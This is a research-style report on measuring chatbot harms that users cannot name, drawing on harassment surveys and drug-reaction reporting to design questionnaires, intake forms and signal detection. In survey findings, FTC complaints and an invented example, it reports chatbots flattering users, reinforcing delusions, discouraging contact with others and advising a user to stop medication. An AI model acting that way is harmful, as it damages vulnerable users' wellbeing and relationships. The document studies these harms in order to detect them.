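| What researchers asked women about | Random samples | Convenience samples |
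|---|---|---|
| "Sexual harassment", with no definition | about 25% | 50% |
| Listed behaviours, such as unwanted sexual attention or coercion | about 40% | 75% |
| Listed behaviours, including sexist or crude conduct without sexual interest | almost 60% | – |

These figures come from a single meta-analysis, *Reported Incidence Rates of Work-Related Sexual Harassment in the United States* (Ilies, Hauserman and colleagues, 2003), which pooled earlier results from 55 random samples with more than 86,000 respondents. On average, 58 per cent of women reported experiencing potentially harassing behaviours and 24 per cent reported experiencing sexual harassment. The task force's 25 per cent is the same finding rounded, so it does not independently confirm it.

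Of every 100 women, 58 report at least one of the behaviours and 24 use the label. If all 24 are among the 58, a survey with questions only about the label would miss the other 34, or 59 per cent of the women who report the behaviours.

That result could change with the length of the list. With the narrower list in the table's second row, a label-only question misses 15 of every 40 affected women, or 38 per cent. The result also assumes that every woman who uses the label would report an event on the list, but some may use it for an experience that no item describes. If 4 of the 24 did so, the label question would find only 20 of the 58 and miss 66 per cent. Different women answered the two kinds of question, so part of the gap may also reflect differences between their workplaces.

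### Survivors who do not use the word

Research on rape avoids this problem, because the same women answer both kinds of question. Researchers typically start with descriptions of sexual acts that happened without consent, and only afterwards ask "Have you ever been raped?" or offer a choice of labels, such as "rape" and "miscommunication". If a woman reports an event that meets their definition of rape but does not call it rape, they classify it as unacknowledged rape.

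Wilson and Miller (2016), in *Meta-Analysis of the Prevalence of Unacknowledged Rape*, pooled 28 such studies covering 5,917 women and estimated that 60.4 per cent of survivors did not call what had happened rape (95 per cent confidence interval 55.0 to 65.6). Many preferred a milder description such as "bad sex". They note that these women are also unlikely to go to the police, seek treatment or tell people close to them. A survey that asks only about the label therefore misses many of the same people that official channels miss.

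Rates in the individual studies ranged from 27.6 to 88.2 per cent and were higher among college students than among other women. They vary too much for researchers to apply the 60 per cent figure to AI. The size of the gap depends on the harm, the people and the definition, so researchers have to measure it each time.

### Surveys of AI users

Some surveys of AI users still ask about harm by name. In *Patient and Family Perspectives on Generative AI Tools in Rare Diseases*, 7 of 115 respondents (6.1 per cent) said they had experienced harm or negative outcomes from a generative AI tool's advice or information. The true rate may well be that low, but the survey could also have missed some harm, because a patient who took bad advice and never connected it with a later setback would have answered no.

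*I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues, November 2026) reports a survey that comes much closer to the method used to study harassment and rape. The researchers collected about 3.3 million posts from 33 Reddit communities and used software to pick out 2,008 that seemed to mention both AI use and severe distress. They read 230 posts closely to build a list of themes, which they turned into survey questions.

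They then surveyed 202 American adults with recent mental health problems who had used a chatbot for emotional support. Participants first said how often a chatbot had behaved in each of fifteen ways, some helpful and some not. They then answered questions about twelve possible outcomes, such as feeling calmer or more alone. They said how often their interactions had been helpful, limited or harmful only after answering these questions.

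Three of the fifteen behaviours counted as "harm-facilitating": encouraging or normalising something harmful, discouraging the person from talking to others, and reinforcing an ungrounded belief. Of the participants, 54.0 per cent had encountered at least one of these, but only 3.0 per cent said their interactions were "often" or "very often" harmful, destabilising or worsening.

The contrast is smaller than it looks, because the first figure includes people who met a behaviour only rarely. The average answer to the harm question, 1.42 on a scale from 1 ("never") to 5 ("very often"), allows a rough correction. The 3 per cent who chose 4 or 5 account for at least 0.09 of the 0.42 above "never", so at most another 33 per cent chose "rarely" or "sometimes". This means that no more than about 36 per cent said their interactions were ever harmful, which still leaves a gap of at least 18 percentage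 points.

Even the 54 per cent may be too low, because some of the items don't ask entirely about specific behaviour. One asks whether the chatbot had reinforced a belief that was "ungrounded, paranoid, or unrealistic". A man who still believes that a chatbot helped him overturn physics will answer "never". A better item would ask whether a chatbot had told him that he had discovered something experts had missed, which he could proudly confirm. Another item asks whether the chatbot encouraged "a harmful behavior", which again requires users to label the behaviour as harmful.

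None of these percentages describes AI users in general. Varadarajan and colleagues selected people with mental health problems from Prolific, a website that pays people to take surveys. In the harassment research, convenience samples gave rates nearly twice as high as random samples did, so a careful list of events does not make up for an unrepresentative sample.

### A questionnaire about personal advice

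A researcher who wants to know whether chatbots harm people who use them for advice about their own lives first needs to collect events, preferably in users' words. *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (2026) is a good source. The posts it covers describe people who quit a chatbot and relapsed, and others who handed in AI-written work containing invented facts and lost confidence in themselves. The researcher can then replace a label question, such as "Are you addicted to a chatbot?", with a question about one of the events behind the label, such as "Have you deleted a chatbot app and then installed it again?"

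As well as events, the questionnaire needs to cover users' reactions, behaviour and decisions. Someone who noticed nothing odd in the conversation may still have noticed a reaction to it, such as tension or a bad night's sleep. Others will recognise only a change in their behaviour or a decision they regret. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* lists compulsive use, disrupted sleep and withdrawal from other people among the harms that can occur even when a chatbot writes nothing overtly unsafe.

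The wording should be plain enough for the youngest respondent. *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents*, a survey of 1,009 people aged 12 to 21, asked about seeking advice "when you feel sad, angry, or nervous" rather than about diagnoses. The survey measured use, not harm, but the same approach would work for harm too.

The six draft items below combine these points. Each begins "In the past three months, when you used a chatbot for advice about your own life, …"

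| | Draft item | What it asks about |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | did it take your side in a disagreement without asking how the other person saw it? | An event that users can notice without judging it |
| 2 | did you feel more tense an hour after a conversation than before you started? | A bodily or emotional reaction |
| 3 | did you decide not to raise a problem with someone because you had already discussed it with the chatbot? | A change in behaviour |
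| 4 | did you follow its advice and later wish you had not? | Later regret |
| 5 | did anything else bother you, even if you find it hard to say why? | Anything the list left out, in the person's own words |
| 6 | did it harm you? | The label |

A full questionnaire would have several items of each of the first four types. It should also include pleasant events, such as help in preparing for a difficult conversation, so that respondents do not feel that the researcher is looking for complaints. Every item except the fifth should offer the same answers, from "never" to "many times", plus "not sure". Researchers could then compare the event rate with the label rate without the correction that the Reddit-based survey needed.

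The question that uses the label "harm" comes last because it could influence the answers to any questions after it. Someone who has just said that a chatbot never harmed them may play down lost sleep to stay consistent, while someone who has just said that it did may look for supporting examples.

These draft questions need testing before anyone relies on them. In pilot interviews, a few people answer them aloud and explain what they took each one to mean. Some might think "take your side" includes ordinary sympathy, in which case the question would count almost everybody.

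Diaries can also test how well people remember what happened. *It Is the Journey* describes users who drift into trouble over days or weeks, and people are poor at recalling gradual change months later. A pilot group could note each evening when they stopped chatting, how they felt and who else they had talked to, and then fill in the questionnaire at the end. If the diaries show later and later nights but the answers show no change, the item on sleep needs rewriting. The diarists should not be part of the main sample, because keeping a diary may itself make people notice a problem, as Felstiner and colleagues feared questions about symptoms would.

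Some changes are easier for other people to see than for the user. Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues (2026), in *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use*, analysed 185 reports of mental health harm that the Human Line Project, a support group, had collected through its website. About half came from people describing themselves, and the rest mostly from relatives, partners and friends. The second group was 54 percentage points more likely to mention social isolation and 38 points more likely to mention loss of insight. Morrin and colleagues suggest that people in a delusional episode may not recognise it, but also that outsiders may be describing the most severe cases. Everyone in the collection had chosen to report a harm, so the reports cannot show how common such harm is. Still, the difference between the two groups is a reason for researchers to also send a short questionnaire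 to someone who knows the respondent well.

### Who decides what counts as harm

Asking about more events nearly always identifies more people, so a researcher who wanted an alarming number could keep adding milder events until most respondents qualified. Critics can fairly object that such a survey counts events as harm when the respondents do not. One of the studies that Wilson and Miller pooled included unwanted sexual contact that followed "a man's continual arguments and pressure". A woman who does not call that rape or assault may have thought about it carefully and disagree with the researchers' definition. Overruling her would conflict with the aim of helping people describe their own experience.

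Researchers can answer much of this objection by publishing the share of people who reported an event, the share who called it harm, and the exact wording of both questions. Readers can then interpret the difference themselves.

They should also ask what the event did to the person. Feldblum and Lipnic cite data from three organisations in which women suffered similar psychological, work and health effects whether or not they considered their experience sexual harassment. *Unacknowledged Rape*, a review by Littleton, Rhatigan and Axsom (2007), concluded more cautiously that rape may have distressing consequences even when the victim does not call it rape. If people who reject the label are affected as badly as those who accept it, their rejection is a poor reason to leave them out of the count.

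The evidence on AI is thinner. Varadarajan and colleagues found that participants whose chatbots agreed with everything they said tended to report worse outcomes (a correlation of 0.39). The link held after they controlled for participants' distress and amount of AI use. But participants answered everything in one sitting, so those who felt worse may have remembered the chatbot less favorably. A survey should at least include questions about sleep and mood for everyone, even people who report no troubling event, so that the affected group can be compared with others.

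The same survey also asked participants who had encountered a behaviour whether a chatbot should behave that way. Of the 55 who answered this about encouragement of a harmful behaviour, 41 said it should not, 8 said it should, and 6 said it depended on the situation. About 28 per cent of the sample had therefore encountered the behaviour, and about 20 per cent had both encountered it and objected to it. The second figure is harder to dismiss as the researchers' own opinion, although it misses cases where people approve of something that is bad for them.

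### What a list leaves out

Asking people about a list of events can reveal only the events that somebody thought to include. Varadarajan and colleagues added three behaviours that they had not found on Reddit. One of them, a chatbot acting like a human therapist, was familiar to 84 per cent of participants, which made it one of the most common experiences in the survey.

A list of events can also be based on the wrong idea of the harm. In *Always Want to Use it for Everything*, Milton, Ajmani and colleagues (2026) surveyed 290 Americans aged 18 to 25, of whom 74 described themselves as dependent on AI chatbots. Those 74 mostly disagreed with the statements on existing scales of AI dependence, such as that they could not bear to lose access. Asking about the label identified people whom the scales missed, the reverse of the pattern for harassment and rape, where asking about events identifies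 people whom the label misses.

The open answers suggest why. Many existing measures draw on clinical ideas about addiction and emotional attachment, whereas these young adults mostly described convenience and lost ability. They turned to a chatbot first for everything, handed over their schoolwork and decisions, and felt their skills fading. One programmer noticed the decline after moving from writing code to reviewing the chatbot's code. Another participant could not start a project without brainstorming with AI, an experience that would make a good item for the next questionnaire.

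Open questions can be simple. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) asked users of companion chatbots how the chatbot had influenced them for the worse. Some saw no negative effect, but others wrote that they now socialised less with real people. Varadarajan and colleagues tried a more structured version. Participants read short first-person stories about using AI and could explain which parts matched their own lives. They often accepted the events but rejected the interpretation. One wrote that all of a story fitted "but I dont feel stuck".

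Comparing each person's answers about events with their answer about harm shows where to look next.

| | Says the chatbot harmed them | Does not say so |
|---|---|---|
| **Reports a listed event** | The person recognises the harm | Either an unnamed harm or a harmless event; check the answers about impact |
| **Reports no listed event** | The list probably lacks something; read the open answer | No sign of a felt harm, though an open answer may still hold one |

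Researchers can turn recurring answers to open questions into new items for the next round. They should keep the old items word for word so they can check whether a rise in the total comes only from the longer list.

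## Taking in reports that fit no category

Surveys detect harm only while researchers are running them. At other times, people who sense that something is wrong have to report it themselves, and many forms first require them to choose a type of problem. Drug regulators have dealt with this difficulty for decades, because patients often notice strange sensations they have no medical term for. One British case is unusually well documented, from the patients' first descriptions to the regulator's files.

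### "Electric head"

In October 2002 the BBC broadcast a documentary about paroxetine, an antidepressant sold in Britain as Seroxat, and viewers sent the programme 1,374 emails. Medawar, Herxheimer and colleagues (2002), in *Paroxetine, Panorama and user reporting of ADRs*, analysed these emails and 862 messages from an online forum that Medawar ran. They judged that the most common and distinctive feature of stopping the drug was a sensation of electric shocks in the head, though they gave no count.

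People trying to stop taking SSRIs and similar antidepressants reported a sensation they called "electric head", "zaps" or "brain shivers". Medawar sent the regulator users' descriptions of it with Social Audit's *"Electric head" symptoms during attempted withdrawal from SSRI etc antidepressants* (2002). One person compared the sensation to goose pimples in the brain and another to clashing lightsabers. Several had struggled to explain it to a doctor. One doctor attributed it to returning anxiety, and the patient was relieved to find other people online with the same symptom.

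*A comparison of adverse drug reaction reports from professionals and users* (Medawar and Herxheimer, 2003) examined 1,370 reports of paroxetine withdrawal from 1990 to 2002, released by the regulator. The reports came from Britain's Yellow Card scheme, which collects suspected adverse drug reactions (harmful and unintended effects of medicines) and at that time accepted reports only from health professionals. The word "electric" appeared in only 56 of them, or 4 per cent.

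Coding then hid most of the reports that did mention shocks. When Medawar asked how staff recorded the symptom, the regulator replied that its dictionary contained the term "electric shock sensation" (Department of Health, *‘Electric head’ symptoms on withdrawal of paroxetine*, 2003). In a second letter, the Medicines Control Agency (2003) explained that this term fell under the more general "paraesthesia", which usually means tingling or pins and needles. The agency's standard printouts listed only the general terms, so a doctor reading the one for paroxetine would have seen no mention of shocks. When the agency searched for the specific term, it found 52 reports for paroxetine.

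Staff had also filed six reports (seven by the 2002 paper's count) as "electric shock" under "injury and poisoning", as if the patients had had an electrical accident. The regulator's newsletter had left out electric shock sensations as early as 1993, when it summarised the first 78 reports of withdrawal and listed insomnia, tremor and confusion among the symptoms. Medawar and Herxheimer found the sensations in five of those reports, more than mentioned any one of those three symptoms.

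The regulator, by then called the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), conceded in *Yellow Card Scheme* (2004) that "paraesthesia" did not accurately reflect what people had reported. It corrected the misfiled records and promised to request a new mapping in the international dictionary. It also defended its system by pointing out that staff investigating a risk could search all the relevant terms and view the original cards, but this helps only after somebody suspects the risk.

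The emails cannot show how common the sensation was, because the senders chose to write in after a critical programme. Medawar was in a long-running dispute with the regulator, and the BBC had paid him and Andrew Herxheimer for their analysis. However, the regulator confirmed the coding errors, so that finding does not depend on the two men's judgement.

The database calculated the onset of a reaction from the day the patient started the drug, so one record gave an onset of 181 days for a suicide that, according to the text, happened four days after the patient abruptly stopped taking paroxetine. In 11 of 91 reports of suicidal behaviour, the text linked the behaviour to an increased dose but the coded fields did not. A form therefore needs fields for what had recently changed as well as when the problem began.

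### What patients add

Britain opened the Yellow Card scheme to patients in October 2005. *Evaluation of patient reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Avery, Anderson and colleagues, 2011) compared the reports that patients and health professionals submitted over the next two years.

| | 5,180 patient reports | 20,949 professional reports |
|---|---|---|
| Median length of the description | 45 words | 15 words |
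| Mention an emotional impact* | 34% | 7% |
| Mention a social impact* | 27% | 7% |
| Include a reaction that the regulator classes as serious | 58.3% | 58.8% |
| Median time from reaction to report | 104 days | 28 days |

*From a close reading of 230 patient reports and 179 professional reports.

Avery and colleagues also tested whether patients' reports helped identify new risks. They looked for statistical signals, which occur when people report a reaction disproportionately often with one drug compared with others. Adding the patients' reports to the professionals' produced 508 signals that neither set had produced alone, but 186 of the professionals' signals disappeared. The combined data contained 47 signals of serious reactions that the drugs' official product information did not list, but eight such signals from the professionals' data were lost. An analyst should therefore test the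 professionals' reports alone as well as the combined data.

Other comparisons suggest that professionals miss some of what patients notice. *The Importance of Direct Patient Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (Sienkiewicz, Burzyńska and colleagues, 2021) summarises an earlier review in which 11 to 35 per cent of the reactions that patients reported were absent from professionals' voluntary reports.

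In Sweden, a consumer association called KILEN ran an online form for reporting adverse drug reactions. Vilhelmsson, Svensson and colleagues studied 442 of its reports on antidepressants in *What can we learn from consumer reports on psychiatric adverse drug reactions* (2011). A "sensation of unreality" came up 57 times, but the drug reference that Swedish doctors used did not list it. The same team reported in *Experiences from consumer reports on psychiatric adverse drug reactions with antidepressant medication* (2012) that 89 per cent of people used the form's optional space for a longer description. Many described blunted emotions, and one 22-year-old woman said she had become like a zombie, indifferent to everything.

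Some researchers doubt the value of such accounts. Aagaard and Hansen (2013), in *Adverse drug reactions reported by consumers for nervous system medications in Europe*, considered the value of consumer reports still unclear because nobody had medically confirmed that the drugs caused the reactions. They also noted that patients tend to describe unspecific symptoms in lay terms. The European data they analysed include entries such as "feeling abnormal", but the researchers had only the coded entries and could not tell whether the patient had been vague or a coder had discarded the detail.

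The Yellow Card scheme also covers digital mental health tools that count as medical devices. Taher, Bhanushali and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging the gap from medical to psychological safety assessment*, asked a panel of 20 experts how to adapt the scheme for these tools. In the final round, 89 per cent agreed that putting every mental health reaction under "psychiatric disorders" risked losing useful detail. The panel wanted four subtypes: self-harm, threats to others, suicidal thoughts or behaviour, and new mental health symptoms. It also wanted each published entry to include the reaction's severity, its duration, whether the person had stopped using the tool, and a free-text description.

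The free text matters most for an unnamed harm, since a report from someone who has gradually stopped trusting their own decisions fits none of the four subtypes. Publicity also matters, because even among these specialists, 83 per cent agreed that they had not known the scheme covered digital tools.

### A form that begins with the person's own account

The following form applies these lessons to AI. It should list sources of urgent help above the first question, because staff may not read a report for several days. It should also say who will read the report and when to expect a reply.

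1. **What happened?** The person gets a large text box, or can record a spoken account. A note beside it explains that they need not know what is wrong or whether the AI caused it.

2. **When did you first notice it?** An approximate answer such as "around Easter" is enough. People often remember events better than dates.

3. **What changed?** This covers changes before the problem, such as a new version of the product or using it for longer, and changes since, such as sleeping less or avoiding a friend.

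4. **What did the system write or do?** The person can describe it from memory or paste in a few lines. They should also be able to answer "nothing in particular", because the harm may come from months of use rather than from one message.

5. **Has anyone else noticed?** Someone who cannot explain a change may still remember a colleague's remark about it.

6. **May we contact you?** The person chooses how and when, and can refuse without losing the chance to report.

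7. **Does any of these categories fit?** This question comes last and is optional. "None of these" and "I don't know" should be separate answers, since the first suggests a missing category and the second an uncertain reporter.

Only the first answer and the name of the AI product should be compulsory. The Yellow Card scheme requires a suspected drug, a suspected reaction, an identifiable patient and an identifiable reporter. For AI, the account of what happened can replace the suspected reaction, because these reporters cannot name the reaction.

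Staff may add their own category later, but they should store it separately from the reporter's choice and leave the original account unchanged. If the British printouts had included even one line of each patient's own words, a reader could have noticed the shocks despite the coding.

The form also needs a telephone version. Avery and colleagues found that people who reported online were younger and more likely to have a degree than those who reported by post or telephone. They also tested telephone reporting with members of the public and found that it worked well.

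### Relatives, interviews and chat logs

Relatives need their own version of the form, because they can describe what they saw but can only guess at what the user felt. It should ask separately for observations, such as "He stopped coming down for dinner in May", and interpretations, such as "the chatbot has taken over his mind", which are also worth keeping. The form should also ask whether the user knows about the report. Staff should not normally contact the user without checking first, since an unexpected call could start a family quarrel or put the relative at risk.

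Some accounts will make sense only after a conversation. The MHRA sought more information on 38 of the 91 reports of suicidal behaviour, and said it had to be selective because it received about 60,000 new reports of all kinds each year. Interviewers looking for unnamed harms should prioritise puzzling accounts as well as those that sound severe.

An interviewer might start with "What made you decide to write to us that day?" and then ask about a typical conversation with the chatbot and about days without it. Asking what else was going on at the time is also useful, because a bereavement or a new medicine could explain any change the user describes. Interviewers should not offer a name for the harm, because users may repeat it instead of using their own words.

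Follow-up is harder when people report anonymously. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) distinguishes between open, confidential and anonymous reports. In confidential reporting, only certain people know who the reporter is. This suits most unnamed harms, since staff can still ask the reporter questions. For people who will only report anonymously, the form could issue a case number and password so they can return to read and answer questions.

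Chat logs are useful evidence but can be extremely private. A conversation about a marriage contains the secrets of a spouse who has not agreed to share them. The form should not ask for a whole log at the start. A short passage with its date and the product's version is often enough for a first reading. If an investigator needs more, the user should be able to remove names and preview the file before sending it. Staff should keep logs apart from contact details, limit who can open them, delete them on a stated date and never use them to train a model.

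### One complaint on two forms

In an invented example, Neil and his sister share the care of their mother, and he drafts his messages to her with a chatbot to avoid starting a row. The messages are polite and accurate, but he and his sister have grown distant, and he has a feeling that the chatbot has something to do with it.

The first form opens with a menu: inaccurate information, offensive content, privacy, billing, technical fault, other. Neil chooses "other" and gets a box that holds 150 characters. He types "It's making things worse with my sister." The company sends an automatic reply, and its monthly summary has one more complaint under "other".

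On the second form, he can describe the problem before classifying it.

| Question | Neil's answer |
|---|---|
| What happened? | "I run my texts past it and they come out calm and fair. She says it's like getting letters from the council." |
| When did you first notice it? | "Around Easter, when Mum went into the home." |
| What changed? | "We used to ring each other. Now I text, because I can check it first." |
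| What did the system write or do? | "It keeps telling me I've been more than reasonable." |
| Has anyone else noticed? | "My daughter asked why I needed twenty minutes to answer 'Are you coming Sunday?'" |
| May we contact you? | "Yes, evenings." |
| Does any of these categories fit? | "I don't know." |

Neil still has no name for the problem, but a reader now has a change in behaviour, an approximate date and a witness. If other people also report that they have stopped phoning relatives, somebody can compare the accounts. The report does not prove that the chatbot caused the rift, because moving a parent into a care home strains many families. An interviewer could ask Neil whether he and his sister get on better when he phones.

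### Where AI users can complain now

In the United States, people can complain about a chatbot to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency. According to Gizmodo's *This Was Trauma by Simulation*, the agency received 93 complaints about ChatGPT over one year, when the product had about 700 million weekly users worldwide. Some people said they could not cancel a subscription, while others described difficulties with mental illness. FedScoop's *Consumer complaints to FTC on AI tools* reported about 200 complaints against major AI companies in an FTC database. Adding the two counts would probably count some complaints twice.

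*Wired* found that at least seven of the complaints since November 2022 describe severe crises, according to B2B News' *ChatGPT accused of causing paranoia, delusions in users* (2025). One person reported a "real, unfolding spiritual and legal crisis", and another called the chatbot's language "emotionally manipulative". *Chatbots Lead Users Into Rabbit Holes* describes a mother's complaint about her son's "delusional breakdown", in which ChatGPT had told him to stop taking his medication and stop listening to his parents. Her complaint illustrates why forms should accept reports from relatives.

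These numbers are tiny compared with the number of people who use chatbots for personal matters. Nearly a fifth of Americans aged 12 to 21 said they had used one for mental health advice in 2025, according to the US Government Accountability Office's *Science & Tech Spotlight* of November 2026. Most may have come to no harm, but a teenager who did would be unlikely to think of writing to a trade regulator, so the small number of complaints is weak evidence that few were harmed.

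The FTC can investigate without waiting for complaints. By the end of September 2026 it had opened an investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies over risks to consumers, and was reportedly preparing to request documents and testimony (Slashdot's *FTC Is Investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and Other AI Companies Over Product Risks* (2026)). If it requests the complaints that users sent directly to the companies, it may learn more from them than from its own complaint database.

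Users can complain directly to a company only if it has a way to receive complaints. Wei and Heim found that some AI developers had no channel for reporting harm, and that existing forms did not always record what harm had occurred. They also describe a public hotline created under SB-53, a California law from September 2025 that requires developers of the most advanced models to report certain safety incidents. Such a hotline may be useful for reporting a dangerous malfunction, but Neil would probably not think to call it.

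Wei and Heim studied incident reporting in nine American industries and concluded that one channel can rarely be used both to learn from mistakes and to punish them. People who fear a fine will not volunteer their mistakes. The aviation regulator therefore has NASA run a voluntary reporting system, which can promise anonymity. AI users have less reason to fear a fine, but they may worry about losing their account or about the company reading an embarrassing conversation. An independent body could reassure them more than the company could.

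They also recommend several channels for different groups, citing pesticide poisoning, which is reported by farm workers, doctors, laboratories and poison control centres, among others. For chatbots, the equivalents might be therapists, teachers and helpline volunteers, who hear about people's troubles even when no one has blamed AI for them. The Human Line Project already collects reports, but from people who suspect that a chatbot has caused harm.

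### What it costs, and how to spot a failing form

Reports in users' own words take time to read. Suppose that one in 100,000 of ChatGPT's 700 million weekly users sent a report each week, and that each took ten minutes to read. The 7,000 reports would take about 1,170 hours, or a working week for about 33 full-time staff. A large company can afford that many staff, but a small charity cannot. Software can help sort the reports, but people should still read a random sample in full, because software may overlook whatever its designers did not expect.

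Some accounts will be too vague to use. In the Swedish study, Vilhelmsson and colleagues set aside 16 of 202 written accounts (about 8 per cent) for containing too little information. Those people had chosen to write about a drug they suspected, so the share could well be higher in reports about AI. One follow-up question may make an unusable report useful, which is another reason to ask people for consent to contact them.

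False reports are harder to measure. A rival company or a prankster could submit dozens, and a sincere person may blame a chatbot for an illness that began earlier. Demanding proof at the start would deter honest reporters who have none. It is better to accept the account, mark it as unverified and check it before anyone publishes a claim about the product. Publicity can also distort the numbers. *Patient Participation and the Use of Ehealth Tools for Pharmacoviligance* (Berrewaerts, Delbecque and colleagues, 2016) describes how Dutch patients' reports about cholesterol drugs rose temporarily after a television programme, while professionals' reports stayed at their usual level.

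Writing about a breakdown can also distress the reporter, and it is worse if nobody replies. Some of the Swedish patients lost confidence in their doctors, who did not believe them, and tried to stop treatment on their own. People should be able to save a report and return to it, skip a question, or tell the story once by phone. Of the British patients Avery and colleagues surveyed, 61 per cent would have liked feedback on their report but only 33 per cent expected any. Staff often cannot say whether the AI caused the harm, but they can tell the reporter that someone has read the account and whether similar ones have arrived.

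An organisation can find many faults in its form from routine statistics. None of the signs below is conclusive, so each needs a check.

| What appears in the data | What may be wrong | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| A large share of reports under "other" | The categories do not fit, or people pick the easiest option | Read a random sample of those reports |
| Many people abandon the form on the same page | That page is confusing, upsetting or intrusive | Watch volunteers complete it, then reword or move the question |
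| Most accounts are only a few words long | The box is too small, or people do not know what to write | Try a larger box and a different prompt |
| Staff and reporters often choose different categories | The category names are ambiguous | Ask reporters what they took the names to mean |
| Few people agree to be contacted | They do not trust the organisation | Offer a case number instead of a name |
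| Many nearly identical reports arrive at once | A campaign, a news story or a real fault affecting many users | Compare dates, wording and product versions |
| Hardly anyone reports | People are unharmed, or do not know the form exists | Survey users about both |

The last problem is common even in well-established schemes. Only 8.5 per cent of British adults had heard of the Yellow Card scheme in 2009, more than three years after it opened to patients. Surveying only people who completed a form can also make the form seem easier than it is. In the survey by Avery and colleagues, 93 per cent of patients who had reported found the form fairly or very easy, but the sample did not include people who had given up.

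The drug studies compared patients with professionals, so they do not show whether putting categories last produces better reports. A company could test this by randomly giving each version of the form to half its users. It could then compare how many people finish each version and how often an independent reader can tell from a report what happened.

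## Finding a pattern in reports that nobody has named

One account like Neil's proves little, so somebody has to notice when other people describe the same thing. Where only a few reports arrive each week, an attentive reader may do this from memory. A regulator or a large company gets too many for that and normally relies on software that counts how often each code appears. The list of codes predates any new harm, so reports of that harm end up scattered among codes for other things, much as the paroxetine shocks ended up under "paraesthesia".

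### How fixed codes split up a new harm

Drug regulators have long experience of this kind of counting. Their usual method, disproportionality analysis, looks for reactions that make up an unusually large share of the reports on one product. Evans, Waller and Davis (2001), in *Use of proportional reporting ratios (PRRs) for signal generation*, developed a simple version using Britain's Yellow Card database:

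PRR = [a / (a + b)] / [c / (c + d)]

Here *a* is the number of reports on the product that carry a particular code, and *b* is the number that do not. The letters *c* and *d* are the same counts for all other products. A ratio of 1 means the code is as common for this product as for the rest, and a ratio of 2 means it is twice as common.

Evans and colleagues required a signal to have at least three cases, a ratio of at least 2, and a chi-squared value of at least 4, which makes it unlikely that the excess is due to chance. They found 481 signals among 15 newly marketed drugs. Of these, 70 per cent were reactions that doctors already knew about, 13 per cent probably came from the disease being treated, and 17 per cent needed further evaluation. Researchers still use similar thresholds, for example in *Comparative analysis of adverse drug reaction reports for leukotriene receptor antagonists*,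 a study of asthma and hay fever drugs.

To see how the method can fail, suppose that a complaints body holds 10,000 reports on AI products, 200 of them about one chatbot. Twenty-four of the 200 describe the same experience, which has no name. Staff must give every report a code, so they divide the 24 evenly among "inaccurate advice", "tone", "overuse" and "relationship problem". Each of those codes already holds 5 per cent of reports for ordinary reasons, or 10 of the 200 about the chatbot and 490 of the 9,800 about other products. The six extra cases bring each code to 16 reports for this chatbot. Suppose also that a reader who knew what to look for would find 49 cases of the same experience among the reports on other products.

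| | This chatbot | Other products | PRR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the four existing codes | 16 of 200 (8%) | 490 of 9,800 (5%) | 1.6 |
| A code for the experience itself | 24 of 200 (12%) | 49 of 9,800 (0.5%) | 24 |

A ratio of 24 would cause alarm, but the software calculates only the four ratios of 1.6, which fall below the threshold. Their chi-squared value, about 3.7, is also too low.

A less demanding rule hardly helps. According to the European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module IX Addendum I* (2017), regulators often ignore the ratio and check whether the lower end of its confidence interval is above 1. The lower end is 0.99 for each of the four codes. One more report under "tone" would trigger an alert, but only about tone, with nothing to connect it to the other three codes.

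The guideline suggests a partial remedy, which is to let staff combine codes that a person reporting a single case could not be expected to choose between without a specialist's help. Combining the four codes leaves the ratio at 1.6 (64 of 200 against 1,960 of 9,800), but the larger numbers raise the lower end of the interval to 1.3, which is enough for an alert. However, it is hard to know which codes to combine. A list of only 20 codes contains 4,845 sets of four, and testing them all would produce many false alarms.

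AI poses a further problem because the method assumes that most of the other products do not cause the reaction. If every chatbot had the same effect, the experience might account for 12 per cent of the reports on each of them, and the ratio would be 1 even with a perfect code. Comparing chatbots with one another can therefore reveal a fault in one product but not a harm that they all share. To find a shared harm, an analyst would have to compare chatbots with other kinds of software, or this year's reports with last year's. Comparisons over time can mislead, though, because reports also rise when more people use a product or when the press covers it, as the European Medicines Agency warns.

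### Reading what is left over

The residual category is the obvious place to look for reports that fit no existing code. In *Sorting Things Out* (1999), Geoffrey Bowker and Susan Leigh Star studied classification systems such as the international list of diseases and causes of death. Most users of a classification ignore headings like "other" and "not elsewhere classified", but Bowker and Star took an interest in them because these headings show where the scheme does not fit the cases people bring to it.

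A reader can take a random sample of the reports under "other", write a one-line description of each in the reporter's own terms, and sort the descriptions into piles. The rarer the harm, the more reports the reader needs to sample, because it takes at least two similar reports to suggest a pattern. If 5 per cent of the "other" reports describe the harm, a sample of 100 will include at least two of them 96 per cent of the time. If only 1 per cent do, the chance falls to 26 per cent.

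Reading the reports coded "other" takes little effort, but in the example above it would have found nothing, because staff had put all 24 reports under named codes. Many offices discourage staff from using "other", since a large "other" category looks like careless work. The sample should therefore also include some reports from the named codes, especially those where the code doesn't seem to fit the account.

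### Grouping whole reports

Software can also group reports by their overall similarity, regardless of the totals for each code. Drug safety researchers tried this method, called cluster analysis, on reports about vaccines against human papillomavirus (HPV), the main cause of cervical cancer. In 2013, Japan had raised concerns about a chronic pain syndrome after vaccination, Denmark about POTS (a disorder in which the heart races when a person stands up), and the Netherlands about long-lasting fatigue. Chandler, Juhlin and colleagues (2016), in *Current Safety Concerns with Human Papillomavirus Vaccine*, suspected that people might be using different terms for similar conditions.

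The researchers took 39,953 reports from VigiBase, the World Health Organization's database of suspected drug reactions, each listing at least two symptoms or other coded terms. The software first put the reports into groups at random. It then calculated how often each term occurred in each group, moved every report to the group it fitted best, and repeated these two steps. Because the outcome depends on the random start, they ran the procedure 100 times and kept reports together only if those reports had landed in the same group at least 90 times.

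The four largest clusters held 71 per cent of the reports and described reactions already listed on the label, such as sore arms, rashes and fainting. Two clinicians reviewed the rest and identified four smaller clusters containing 694 reports in total. The most common terms in these clusters were headache and dizziness, along with fatigue or fainting. Only 15 per cent of the 694 reports included one of the diagnoses under discussion, so searching for those diagnoses would have missed most of them.

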